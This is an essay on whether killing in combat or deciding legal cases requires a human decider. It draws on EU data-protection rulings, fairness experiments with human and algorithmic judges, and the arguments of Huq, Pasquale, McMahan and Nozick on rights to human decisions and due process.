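European law comes closer to a general rule in favour of human decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) notes that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reads this as a prohibition in principle, which applies without anyone having to invoke it.

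But Mondaq's *Algorithmic Scoring and the CJEU Decision on Shufa* lists three exceptions to the prohibition. An organisation may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the GDPR still lets the person give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

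The GDPR rule is weaker than Asaro's principle because it allows exceptions that the principle does not. A legislature or the person affected can allow a machine to replace the human decider. The rule also lets human involvement wait until after the machine has decided. This is reasonable for a loan, which a bank can still grant later, but human review after a strike cannot help someone the strike has killed.

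An organisation might try to avoid the word "solely" by having an employee sign off on each result. The CJEU dealt with a version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates them. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The CJEU disagreed, the National Law Review reports, and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, an important fact was that a low score led this bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

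In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court looked at one defendant's sentence and accepted the judge's word that the score had not changed it, whereas the CJEU considered what usually followed from a low score. If a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 low-scoring applicants, the loan officer may sincerely say each time that he weighed the whole file, but the pattern suggests that his weighing rarely matters. The CJEU's test is harder to evade, and it could equally be applied to soldiers who approve a machine's targets. But the court gave no percentage, so it is unclear how its test would apply to a bank whose staff overrode the score one time in ten.

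The CJEU addressed secrecy in a 2025 ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check, and the customer wanted to know how the check worked. The court held that the company must explain, in terms the customer can understand, which personal data it used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, but saying how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. Loomis received no such explanation. Under a similar rule, someone would have had to tell him roughly what his score would have been with, say, four arrests instead of 12.

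Criminal trials and sentencing fall under a companion directive on police and criminal justice rather than the GDPR itself. The directive too forbids decisions based solely on automated processing unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds rules for the systems themselves. It classes systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Makers of such systems must keep records and allow for human oversight, among other duties. These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027. The Act's preamble also says that the final decision must remain a human activity.

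The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes because, according to its preamble, defence policy belongs to the member states and international law is the more suitable framework for weapons. The exclusion is therefore not evidence that European lawmakers think a person under attack is owed less than a defendant. But a critic who wants to extend the rule for judges to weapons has to supply their own argument.

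### How automation removes notice and hearing

Unlike Loomis, many of the people in Citron's study of American agencies did not know that a program had assessed them and could not challenge the result in open court. The government's "No Fly" program labelled people as terrorists without notifying them. Other programs searched for parents who owed child support and prompted state agencies to sue them. Some of these people had been wrongly identified and never received notice, so they lost by default.

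Even people who get a hearing may gain little from it. Citron argues that hearing officers tend to assume the computer is right, which makes the hearing less likely to correct a mistake.

American administrative law ordinarily distinguishes between making a rule, which an agency opens to public comment, and deciding a person's case, for which it owes that person notice and a chance to be heard. Citron's less familiar point is that an automated system does both at once and follows the safeguards of neither. Programmers inevitably change a rule when they turn it into code, and the changed rule may then govern thousands of cases without anyone outside the agency having seen it. Agencies may also come to prefer policies that reduce to simple questions and answers, because those that need discretion are harder to program. *The Automated Administrative State*, a later article, goes further and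 argues that agencies owe their authority to their expertise and flexibility, and give up both when they automate.

Wrongful default judgments are accuracy problems that better data might prevent. Code raises a different problem, because a program can apply a rule without error even if nobody with authority chose that rule. An army could have the same problem if engineers, rather than commanders, in effect decided what counts as an enemy vehicle.

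None of this shows that a human must decide each case. An agency can program a system to send notices, record its reasons and publish its rules. Citron's own remedies largely take this approach. She proposes replacing part of the contest between the parties with official checks on the system's quality, and making the rules in the code more transparent. *The Automated Administrative State* also accepts automation that strengthens the basis for an agency's authority.

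### Experiments on human and machine judges

Experiments can test whether people consider machine judges unfair. For their first study, in September 2020, Chen and colleagues recruited 1,710 American adults, chosen to match the national population. Each participant read one story in which a 25-year-old named John Smith lost his case. In one version an arbitrator refused him a refund for a $2,500 camera, in another a court denied him bail on a drugs charge, and in the third he received the maximum sentence for manslaughter, 15 years.

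The researchers randomly varied three other things. The decider was either a human or an algorithm, and the story described both as highly competent. John either had a hearing or did not. In the algorithm's hearings, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. The decision was either interpretable or not. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had counted and what would have happened if that factor had been different.

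Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7 and, on average, rated the algorithm 0.466 points lower than the human. A hearing raised the rating by 0.297 points, and an interpretable decision raised it by 0.305.

In March 2021, the team repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story. The gap in perceived fairness between human judges and algorithms was somewhat larger, at 0.578 points. A hearing added 0.287 points and an interpretable decision added 0.295, for a total of 0.582, so an algorithm that provided both scored about as well as a human judge who provided neither. The researchers call this "algorithmic offsetting" and conclude that human judges have no irreducible advantage in perceived fairness.

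The offsetting works only if the machine offers a better procedure than the human does. The average ratings in the second study, calculated from the published regression results, show what happens when the two offer the same:

| Procedure | Human judge | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Decision not interpretable | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
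| Interpretable decision | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

A hearing helped both the human and the machine. It helped the human slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither safeguard narrowed the gap between a human and a machine that followed the same procedure. People can cite these results to argue that a human judge adds something of his own, or that the addition is small and easily outweighed.

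Ratings of the procedure also depended far more on the story than on the decider. In the first study, the human arbitrator who refused the refund averaged 3.59, and the algorithm that sentenced John to 15 years in prison averaged 4.42. The researchers suggest that people may distrust private arbitration. Participants may also have felt that John deserved both his sentence and his refund, in which case their ratings of the procedure partly reflect their view of the result.

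The gap was 0.56 points for manslaughter and 0.35 for a camera, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If people objected to machines mainly because of the high stakes or the moral judgement involved in a sentence, the gap should have been much wider for manslaughter. The comparison with the courts assumes strong resistance to machine sentencing in particular, but these participants showed moderate resistance to machine deciders in general.

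In an exploratory analysis of the second study, the researchers attributed 29.3% of the gap to a belief that the algorithm was less accurate, 27.3% to a belief that it was less thorough, 12.0% to doubts about whether it understood John's perspective, and only 2.0% to a sense that John had less of a voice. They acknowledge that the analysis depends on a strong assumption that they cannot test with the data.

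They infer that the gap may shrink or even reverse as algorithms prove more accurate. It may, but by their own figures accuracy does not explain about 70% of the gap. Participants read that the algorithm predicted risks "to a very high degree of accuracy", the same words used for human judges, but many evidently did not believe it. This complicates philosophical arguments that ask people to imagine a machine that never errs, because those who still feel that something is wrong may be doubting the description.

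These studies predate the language models that most people now picture when they hear of an AI judge. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner, a law professor and the son of the judge in the parking case, and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court. The judges responded to sympathy but not precedent, while GPT-4o responded to precedent but not sympathy, even when prompts urged it to behave more like a human judge.

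The experiment used only one model, now an old one, and one case. Still, the result is relevant to the discretion to hold fire, because a decider who ignores sympathy follows the law more faithfully but gives up a possible source of mercy. Whether that makes GPT-4o the better judge depends on what judges are for, which the experiment was not designed to settle.

### What people accept and what they are owed

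Fairness ratings measure what people find fair, not what a court owes a defendant. Chen and colleagues warn that a government could raise its ratings while treating people worse, by holding long hearings that never change a result or by issuing soothing but false explanations. If the gap in ratings between human and machine judges disappeared because people had grown used to machine judges, a defendant with a right to a human decision would still have it. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, a 2021 book chapter, makes a similar point about consent, arguing that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if some utilitarian calculation suggests that they would be better off.

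The ratings are still of some use in the argument, because many defences of a human decision begin from the intuition that a machine judge would be unfair. If that intuition rests largely on a belief that machines are careless or inaccurate, it does little to support a principle that is supposed to hold however accurate the machine is.

People are more willing to obey courts they consider fair, which also gives a government a practical reason to keep human judges, even if defendants have no right to them. In war, the same reason could apply to people living where the weapons are used, because an army may need their cooperation, but it could not apply to the person killed.

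## Whether there is a right to a human decision

European law has recognised some form of a right to a human decision since 1978, when France forbade courts to judge a person's conduct on the basis of an automatic personality profile. The best-known successor is Article 22 of the GDPR. Lawmakers have said little about why anyone should have such a right. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, looked for a justification and found none that would support a general right. He considered cases in which a state uses a machine to grant someone a benefit or to coerce them, as in welfare, bail and parole. If he is right, the comparison with the courts is much weaker, because critics of autonomous targeting cannot extend to people under attack a right that defendants do not have.

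### When the human has to decide

A program that recommends whether to jail a defendant before trial depends on human judgements made before it processes the defendant's case. Its designers choose the type of model and the past cases used to train it. They decide whether "failure" means a new arrest or a missed court date, and they set the score above which the program recommends jail.

Huq infers that a right to *some* human involvement would change nothing, because every existing system already satisfies it. The right has to mean that a person exercises judgement after the machine has classified someone, or that the person affected can avoid the machine altogether. He compares this to the difference between a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, which lawmakers set before anyone drives, and an instruction to drive reasonably, whose meaning a court decides after the event.

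Huq then asks why it should matter when the human judgment is made. A designer who thinks carefully about all defendants in advance may do better than a tired magistrate who sees one of them months later. Without an answer, he writes, the demand for human review may be "little more than an aesthetic preference". The obvious answer is that nobody can consider in advance anything peculiar to a defendant who has not yet been arrested. Whether that is a real loss depends on how a later decision-maker would use that information.

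### Whether human minds are easier to read

Huq doubts the common view that, in general, judges can explain their decisions and machines cannot. Scientists have no accepted theory of how brains produce decisions, and people often cannot say how they reached a conclusion. To understand other people's decisions, we guess at their beliefs and ask them questions, and courts have elaborate rules of evidence to deal with the answers.

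Investigators can examine a machine's decisions too, by changing one input to see whether the result changes or by building a simpler model that approximates the original. They can also require designers to build in tamper-evident records of what each part of the system did.

This defeats the claim that human decisions are always more transparent, but it does not show that a particular machine is transparent enough. The person affected needs to be able to find out what would have changed the result, and a given machine may make that easier or harder than a given judge would.

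### Accuracy overall and in the single case

Huq examines four possible grounds for the right, the first of which is accuracy across the whole population. American law does not clearly give anyone a personal right to a true verdict. The Supreme Court has left open whether a prisoner who is in fact innocent has a constitutional claim for that reason alone. People are instead entitled to a process with a tolerable overall error rate, and machines often make fewer errors than people at prediction. Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that using a machine's forecasts could cut repeat offending among released defendants from 20% to 10%. Other researchers dispute that anyone can forecast violence by a particular person, and all his evidence dates from 2020 or earlier. Still, if the right depends on humans being more accurate, it does not apply where machines are at least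 as accurate.

A harder case is the person whom a generally accurate system gets wrong. Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. Nobody found the error until one conscientious person looked into it. Taylor had information that the system lacked, which seems a good reason to let people like her speak to a human being. This is the more practical half of Huq's second ground, the affected person's interest in taking part and giving reasons.

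He replies that the human reviewer would also hear from people whom the machine had rightly refused. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and all 1,000 appeal. If the reviewer corrects 80 of the 100 wrong refusals but also believes one in ten of the other 900 applicants, 20 wrong refusals remain and 90 people receive benefits by mistake. The total number of errors rises from 100 to 110.

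The figures are invented, but Huq cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a statistical risk tool made its predictions less accurate. He also notes that differences between federal judges' sentences grew, and in some places almost doubled, after the Supreme Court made numerical sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005. He accepts that more variation does not necessarily mean more error, because what counts as an error depends on the purpose of punishment. He adds that people with money and education are more likely to appeal, that a new fact is useless if the rule gives it no weight, and that repairing the system helps everyone rather than only the person who appeals.

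These are good reasons not to assume that a human check helps. But counting errors gives a wrongful refusal the same weight as a wrongful grant. In the example, leaving aside his salary, the reviewer is worth having if a wrongful refusal does more than 1.125 times the harm of a wrongful grant. Criminal law treats convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one by a much larger ratio. Repairing the system also doesn't help Taylor if the repair comes a year after she needed a home. She therefore still has a claim to a hearing in some situations, but it is a claim to have the mistake corrected, and a machine that could take in and check her evidence might satisfy it.

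### Taking part for its own sake

People may also value taking part when nothing they say could change the outcome, and Mashaw's dignitary theory protects this interest. Huq finds little sign of it in American law. Criminal defendants may represent themselves even if they would do better with a lawyer, but the same constitutional amendment lets them choose a lawyer, so he reads it as protecting the choice of who speaks rather than personal involvement. This is weak evidence, since choosing a spokesman is a way of taking part, and Huq accepts that legal practice is only a rough guide to moral value.

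His argument about dignity is better. A welfare claimant may have to reveal her failings to a powerful stranger who decides her case in minutes and may simply dislike her, so she could well prefer a machine. Participants in the fairness experiments rated human decision-makers somewhat higher, but they were reading about another person's case, and an average rating is weak evidence of what any one claimant would find humiliating.

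Huq also considers mercy, which is close to the discretion to hold fire that Article 36 emphasises. He argues that nobody is entitled to mercy because it is discretionary, and that the hope of it is a poor basis for a right. This does not rule out a right to be *considered* for mercy. A prisoner has no right to a pardon but may have a right to have someone read the petition. Such a right makes sense only where the law leaves the decider free to be lenient.

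### Reasons and the people who give them

The third ground is that a state may have a duty to act on reasons when it coerces people, whatever those people want. Huq answers that states often give no reasons. Police stop people in the street, the Supreme Court declines to hear appeals, and legislatures pass statutes, all without much explanation. He also says that machine decisions have reasons, which the designers supplied in advance. Once written into code, those reasons may be harder for officials to manipulate than the reasons in a judge's opinion.

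His examples are weaker than they look. A statute applies to everyone, and a refusal to hear an appeal leaves in place an earlier decision that often came with reasons. American police may not stop someone on a hunch, so an officer must be able to give a reason if a court later asks.

Machines can now also write reasons for individual cases. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the Cornell law professor Frank Pasquale discusses a plan by Nevada's unemployment agency to have a Google system analyse hearing transcripts and recommend rulings, which a human referee would review and sign. The agency expected to cut the work on a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Pasquale argues that in many cases a person must work out the reasons in response to what the applicant said, rather than just sign a plausible text. He makes an exception for decisions that are both simple and minor, such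 as a ticket for running a red light, when it is caught on video, provided that the driver can soon appeal to a person.

He finds support in *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about land that Indigenous women considered sacred. A minister who was required to consider representations relied on a summary, and the judges held that he had to apply his own mind to the contents of the documents. American courts can be less strict. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, an earlier chapter by Pasquale, describes a 2003 ruling that accepted the work of an immigration appeals official who had dealt with more than 50 cases in a day, at about ten minutes each. An Australian judge, by contrast, found 43 minutes too short for a minister to consider two cases with over 700 pages of material.

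Pasquale's deeper claim is that a language model only predicts the words that someone who appreciated the applicant's situation would use. If he means that only human thought can count as considering a case, he is repeating Asaro's constitutive claim, which needs the same further support here.

A more useful version of the argument concerns whether the reasons affect the result. Suppose a system refuses a claim and then generates a justification, which the claimant proves false. If the system would just generate another one, her reply was pointless. A human referee who signs without reading gives her no more than the machine does. She needs a decider, human or not, who would change the decision if she had a good answer to the stated reasons.

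### Evidence about this person

The state might also have to treat each person as an individual and not as a member of a group. Huq replies that a machine can use individualised evidence and a human can rely on statistics, so the difference does not depend on which of them decides. He accepts that the kind of evidence sometimes matters, and explains why with an example. A laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers that it is probably blue now, while a friend who walks past sees that it is. If the screen had been green, the friend's belief would have been different but the owner's would have been the same.

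The same distinction matters when courts assign responsibility. If 90% of the people at a concert climbed the fence to get in, a court might fine everyone present because each of them probably did. Those who bought tickets would be fined too, so the fine would give nobody a reason to buy one. Huq grants that purely statistical evidence fails to deter in such cases and may be a poor basis for blame. He sees no such problem with predictions, such as those used in bail decisions, because they are not findings that the person has done anything.

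He adds that deterrence is the state's interest and gives the individual no grounds for complaint. That seems wrong, because the woman who bought a ticket can object that the court treated what she did as irrelevant. But her complaint is about the evidence, so a machine that had a record of her ticket would treat her better than a judge who relied on the percentages.

Human involvement does not guarantee respect for the individual either. A German law allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked plane, but only on the defence minister's order. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the law in 2006, partly because it treated the people on board as objects.

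### A judge who could stand in the defendant's place

Pasquale's chapter defends the right that Huq rejects. It lists four features of due process that a state must provide in all but the most trivial or routine cases:

1. a chance to explain one's case;
2. a judgement by a human;
3. an explanation of that judgement;
4. an appeal.

To show why people should not be able to trade these rights away, he imagines a disability scheme that pays an extra $20 a month to claimants who let a program monitor their social media and end their benefits without appeal. If most claimants accept, officials may start to suspect those who refuse of hiding something, so refusing also puts claimants at a disadvantage.

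The second feature is the controversial one. Pasquale says that, as far as he can tell, no court of final authority has decided whether due process requires a human. He infers that it does from a line of cases in which everyone involved was human. This inference has the same weakness as Asaro's appeal to the Geneva Conventions, whose drafters were not choosing between humans and machines.

He takes a better argument from the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, whose 2019 article he quotes. They argue that judgement in a democracy must be "role-reversible", meaning that those who judge could also be judged under the same process. The judge can then say that the community has imposed these constraints on itself, and that today they happen to fall on the defendant. The defendant can say that the process is partly his own. A machine cannot take part in this exchange, because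 it cannot go to prison or lose its income. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson hold that role-reversibility has value even if it does not make decisions more accurate.

This is the best argument for premise 2, because it rests on something a perfectly accurate machine would lack and does not make justice human by definition. But it has two difficulties.

One objection to the role-reversal requirement is that courts do not always meet it. A judge who is a citizen can order a foreigner's deportation, although nobody could lawfully deport the judge. Defenders of role reversal could say that such hearings are defective, or they could require only that the judge be the kind of being who could suffer a similar loss and understand what it means. This weaker requirement fits more of what courts do, but it gives up the idea of a community that binds itself, which explained why role reversal mattered.

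The other difficulty is Huq's point about timing, that the legislators and engineers who write a machine's rules may have to live under them too. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson require the person who *applies* the rule to be subject to it, partly because they think such a person will take the decision seriously. That claim about behavior is less convincing when the official has 50 cases to finish before the evening.

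Pasquale also limits his position in ways that matter outside the courtroom. He cites *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), in which the Supreme Court required some kind of hearing before a school suspends a student. The Court let schools remove a dangerous student first, as long as they held the hearing soon afterwards. Pasquale also bases the need for a "true human face of the state" on the state's duty to serve its people, and writes that soldiers at war may hide their faces but police do not.

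### Effects beyond the single case

The fourth ground Huq examines is the effect of automation on society. Human decisions take time and money, so a state that must use them will act less often. Huq gives the example of a drone that kills without human involvement. If keeping a person in the loop reduced the use of such drones "without serious cost to a war effort", he thinks it would be plausible to speak of an obligation to keep one there. Human deciders can also keep the law open to revision, and they may restrain the power of whoever owns the data and the computers.

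Huq replies that these benefits depend on the setting, that other arrangements such as regular audits may secure them, and that scattered individuals rarely correct an imbalance of power by exercising their rights. He concludes that the benefits are matters of institutional design and do not give anyone a personal right. This seems correct, but a state can pass a law or sign a treaty without first finding a personal right. The social effects could therefore justify a ban on autonomous weapons, though they could not establish the procedural objection that the weapon wrongs the person it kills.

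### A better decision, and a duty to automate

Huq tentatively proposes a different right, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He means a decision by a system that is not trained on flawed data, meets its industry's performance standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality. His definition is broader than the statistical sense of calibration, in which, for example, about 70% of people given a 70% risk of offending go on to offend. The right would let people challenge a bad system in court, but not insist on a human decision.

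He restricts this to decisions suited to machines. A machine should not decide where there is too little data, where what we want to know has no measurable proxy, or where the question is partly moral. By his account, this excludes much of what happens at civil and criminal trials. Under this restriction, a machine may forecast reoffending for a sentencing judge but may not decide what punishment a crime deserves. His article therefore does not challenge much of the courtroom example on which the comparison relies. Language models have since made it easy to get a machine's answer to a moral question, but a fluent answer does not show that a court should defer to it.

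Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, endorses most of this in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He favours a right to the better decision, whoever or whatever makes it, and thinks people may one day demand machine decisions as a right. He notes that eBay uses an automated tool to settle some disputes between buyers and sellers, and that customers who have used it are more likely to return to the site than those who never had a dispute.

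Orly Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes further and proposes a duty to use AI where it outperforms people, and a ban on human intervention in some circumstances. She wants lawmakers to compare AI with people on performance, reach, opacity, how easily others can trace failures, capacity to improve, and liability. Her best example is aviation, where aircraft that fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation must be on autopilot. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave up a program that was good at locating defective water pipes, because residents objected. The city found far fewer defective pipes once people made the choices instead.

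In both examples everyone agrees on what success is, such as a plane holding its altitude. Lobel is less convincing when she extends the argument to criminal justice and says the evidence shows that tools like COMPAS reduce racial bias overall, since studies of COMPAS conflict and people disagree about which errors to count. The right Coglianese proposes has a similar difficulty. If "better" means more accurate, his proposal assumes that procedure has only instrumental value. If "better" includes being heard by someone who could be in the same position, a human decision may be better despite its errors.

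### When each ground applies

The arguments for a human decision do not support anything as general as premise 2. They do support narrower claims, some of which a suitable machine could satisfy, and each depends on facts about the situation:

| Ground | What has to be true for it to apply |
|---|---|
| Fewer harmful errors | A human check prevents more harm than it causes, counting wrongful action and wrongful inaction. |
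| A hearing | The person knows something relevant that the machine does not, the rule lets it change the result, and there is time to hear it beforehand or a way to undo the harm afterwards. |
| Consideration for mercy | The law permits the harsh decision but does not require it, and the decider has the time and authority to be lenient. |
| Reasons open to reply | The person, or someone acting for them, can learn the reasons and answer them, and a good answer would change the result. |
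| Individualised evidence | The decision holds the person responsible for a past act. This calls for a human only if the human has evidence about the act that the machine lacks. |
| Moral judgement | The rule asks a question about values that no agreed measure can answer. |
| Role reversal, strict version | The decider and the person affected belong to a community that governs itself, and the same process could be used against the decider. |
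| Role reversal, weaker version | The decider could suffer a similar loss and actually thinks about what it would mean for this person. |
| Restraint on the state | Requiring a human makes the state use a power less, less use is desirable, and no simpler limit would work as well. This gives the individual no personal claim. |

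## Whether killing in combat requires a fair process

Premise 3 of the procedural objection is that a military force owes each person it sets out to kill in combat the same kind of process a court owes a defendant. Asaro inferred this directly from the idea that a decision to kill overrides the right to life. But states kill people for different reasons, and a trial makes sense for only some of those reasons.

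### Execution, self-defence and policing

An execution punishes a past wrong. A prisoner in custody threatens nobody outside his cell, so only what he did could justify killing him. The state therefore has to establish what he did, and it has time to hold a trial because he is already in custody.

Self-defence is a response to a present threat. If a man runs at you with a knife, you may kill him if nothing less will stop him, and you don't owe him a hearing first. If he drops the knife and runs away, you may no longer kill him, although he is now guilty of a serious crime.

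Police officers may also kill only to stop a threat, but they act for a state that has authority over the suspect, and they must follow stricter rules. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) cites international standards that require every use of force to be necessary and proportionate to the threat, and that allow lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. The UN's 1990 principles on police use of firearms also require officers to identify themselves and give a warning, with time for the suspect to heed it, unless this would put someone in danger. A warning serves part of the purpose of a hearing, because it tells the suspect what is about to happen and lets him respond, for example by putting down a knife.

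Combat fits none of these models well. A soldier may shoot an enemy who is asleep and poses no threat at that moment. He does not have to try to arrest the enemy first, as a police officer would. The killing is also not a punishment, because it does not depend on what the enemy has done.

But an army can drift from combat into punishment. In May 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that an Israeli task force was trying to kill or capture everyone who took part in the attack of October 7, 2023. Its targets ranged from senior Hamas commanders to a man who had driven a tractor through the border fence. Just Security's *"Hunting" the October 7 Attackers* explains that someone who took part in the massacre is a lawful target today only if he still belongs to an armed group or is taking a direct part in hostilities. Lawyers in the Israeli army reportedly gave similar advice, that the law of war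 lets armies kill to prevent attacks but not to punish them, though an army spokesperson appeared to reject these accounts. If a man left Hamas two years ago and an army kills him for what he did in 2023, it is executing him and should have given him a trial. This objection applies whether a sniper or a machine fires the shot.

Governments also disagree about which model applies to armed groups. During the Palestinian uprising of 2001, the American ambassador to Israel condemned Israel's killings of militants as extrajudicial. In The Intercept (2018), an Israeli military lawyer recalls former US senator George Mitchell telling her unit that terrorists were criminals and that Israel could only arrest them, while her side thought it was fighting a war. By 2002, the United States had begun such killings itself.

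### Status, care and process

People who think about what attackers owe their targets mostly hold one of three views, which can be called the status view, the care view and the process view.

On the status view, belonging to the enemy's forces is enough to make someone a target, and an attacker owes that person no process. The philosopher Michael Walzer treats war differently from crime because, as *Article 51 Self-Defence Against Individuals* summarises his position, war is a confrontation between groups and has its own special code, while peacetime criminal law follows the ordinary morality of individuals. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, gives the example of an artillery operator who fires a mortar shell at enemy positions. The shell may kill one soldier and not another, and the only explanation is that the dead man was a combatant in the wrong place. Leveringhaus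 argues that if this does not violate the man's dignity, neither does a machine that picks him out from among other combatants.

The status view works well when both sides wear uniforms, because uniforms show who belongs to the enemy, but much less well against armed groups whose members dress like everyone else. Issacharoff and Pildes (2013) point out in *Targeted Warfare* that such people rarely join in any formal or visible way, so the best evidence that a man belongs is often something he has done. Lawyers also disagree about what counts as belonging. The United States claims the right to attack any member of a hostile armed group. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would limit this to members with a continuing combat role, which excludes a man who only keeps the accounts.

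On the care view, an attacker must take reasonable care to get the facts right. The law of war includes duties of this kind, called precautions in attack. They do not require certainty. According to Just Security, the legal test is whether the available information reasonably establishes that the person is a lawful target. On the care view, the attacker has to hear the person's side only if that would help avoid a mistake. Procedure therefore matters only as a means to correct results, and a sufficiently accurate machine could meet the standard.

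On the process view, a state that targets a particular individual owes that person more than care. It might have to tell people that they are on a target list, let someone argue against each listing before an independent official, and investigate every strike afterwards. This needn't amount to a trial. Oddly, though, the view gives a bomb-maker more protection than a conscript who has never fired a shot.

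A defender could explain the difference by saying that analysts may mistake a shopkeeper for a bomb-maker, but nobody is likely to mistake one for a uniformed soldier in a trench. That is a good explanation, but it justifies the extra process by the errors that process prevents, which reduces the process view to the care view. To keep the two views distinct, the defender has to show that the state wrongs the bomb-maker himself if it identifies him correctly but by a bad method.

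### Whether a bad method can wrong a liable person

Jeff McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), gives the best-known modern account of liability. On his account, a person is liable if he is morally responsible for an unjust threat and killing him is a necessary and proportionate way to avert it. Killing a liable person does not violate his rights. Liability differs from desert, because a murderer who now threatens nobody may deserve punishment without being liable to defensive killing. Liability depends on what the target has done and the danger he poses, not on how much the attacker knows.

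In a hypothetical case, a soldier knows that one of two men in a café is about to set off a bomb. He could find out which by looking at their hands, but he tosses a coin instead, shoots one of them, and happens to hit the bomber. The soldier has behaved appallingly, but on McMahan's account the dead man had lost his right not to be shot. The survivor has the better complaint, because he faced a one-in-two chance of dying for nothing.

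McMahan's account allows some procedural claims. If the bomber would have surrendered after a warning, and there was time to give one, killing him was unnecessary and he was not liable to be killed. He could object to the missing warning because it would have saved his life, but he has no such objection to a missing step that would have changed nothing.

Robert Nozick discussed almost the same question in chapter 5 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined people who live without a state and enforce their own rights, and asked whether they may resist others who want to punish them by unreliable methods. He considered a right to have one's guilt determined by the known procedure least likely to convict an innocent person. He also thought people may resist a procedure until they have seen enough information to show that it is reliable and fair.

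But Nozick doubted that a guilty person has much of a complaint when an unreliable procedure correctly finds him guilty. He suggested that the duty might instead come from the situation of the person who acts. If an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain condition holds, we may not do it until we have confirmed, from the best position we can feasibly reach, that it does. Someone who punishes a guilty man on a hunch breaks this duty without violating the man's rights. Nozick did not settle on either explanation.

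Neither explanation supports the procedural objection. If the duty comes from the attacker's position, the coin-tossing soldier acts wrongly but does not wrong the bomber. The objection, however, is that an autonomous weapon wrongs the person it kills. If the target has a right, it is a right to the least dangerous known procedure. Should a machine turn out to make fewer mistakes than soldiers, that right would favour using the machine.

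The best reply comes from *Carey v. Piphus*, in which the court treated a missing hearing as a wrong to the students even if their suspensions were justified. But a school claims authority over its students. It tells them to accept its rulings and punishes them if they don't, so a student can reasonably ask for a say in return. An attacking army makes no such demand of enemy soldiers, who may lawfully shoot back. Where an army does claim authority, as it does over prisoners and people in territory it occupies, the students' argument is much stronger.

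McMahan's account is also a problem for the status view. He denies that soldiers become liable simply by fighting, and thinks those who fight for a just cause by permissible means keep their right not to be killed. If so, the enemy gravely wrongs many lawful targets by killing them. A hearing would not help them, because the enemy's officers usually believe their own side is right. McMahan accepts that the law should keep treating soldiers on both sides alike, partly because nobody could settle these questions during a war.

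### Where process begins in law

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require a trial before anyone may execute a fighter who is out of the fight. Article 3, which is common to all four conventions, includes this among its minimum rules for armed conflicts that are not between states. It protects people who take no active part in hostilities, including fighters who have surrendered or been wounded or captured. The trial must be held by a regularly constituted court that offers the recognised judicial guarantees. An army may therefore shoot a rebel during a battle, but once it captures him, it may not execute him without a trial. Capture does not change his guilt, but his captors now control him and have time to hear him.

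*Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) drew a similar line for detention. Yaser Hamdi was an American citizen whom Afghan allies of the United States captured in 2001 and handed over to American forces. The government held him in the United States without charge. In the leading opinion, four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court applied the three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* and concluded that a citizen in Hamdi's position must receive notice of the factual basis for classing him as an enemy combatant, and a fair opportunity to rebut it before a neutral decision-maker. The government could rely on hearsay and benefit from a presumption in favour of its evidence. The justices added that this process is due only once the government decides to keep holding someone, not when soldiers first capture him on the battlefield.

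Justice Thomas objected in dissent that this reasoning would also seem to require the government to notify people it planned to bomb, since a bomb takes a life and detention takes only liberty. He mentioned a 2002 CIA drone strike in Yemen that destroyed a car with an American citizen inside. Thomas meant this as a reason to deny Hamdi a hearing, but a critic of autonomous weapons could accept the inference and demand a hearing before the strike.

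Neither conclusion follows. The *Mathews* test also asks how much of a burden a safeguard would impose and whether it would help, and a hearing for a prisoner interferes with a battle far less than a hearing for a man with a rifle. Thomas's example does show that the size of the loss cannot by itself determine how much process someone should get, so killing does not necessarily require the most process just because it takes the most.

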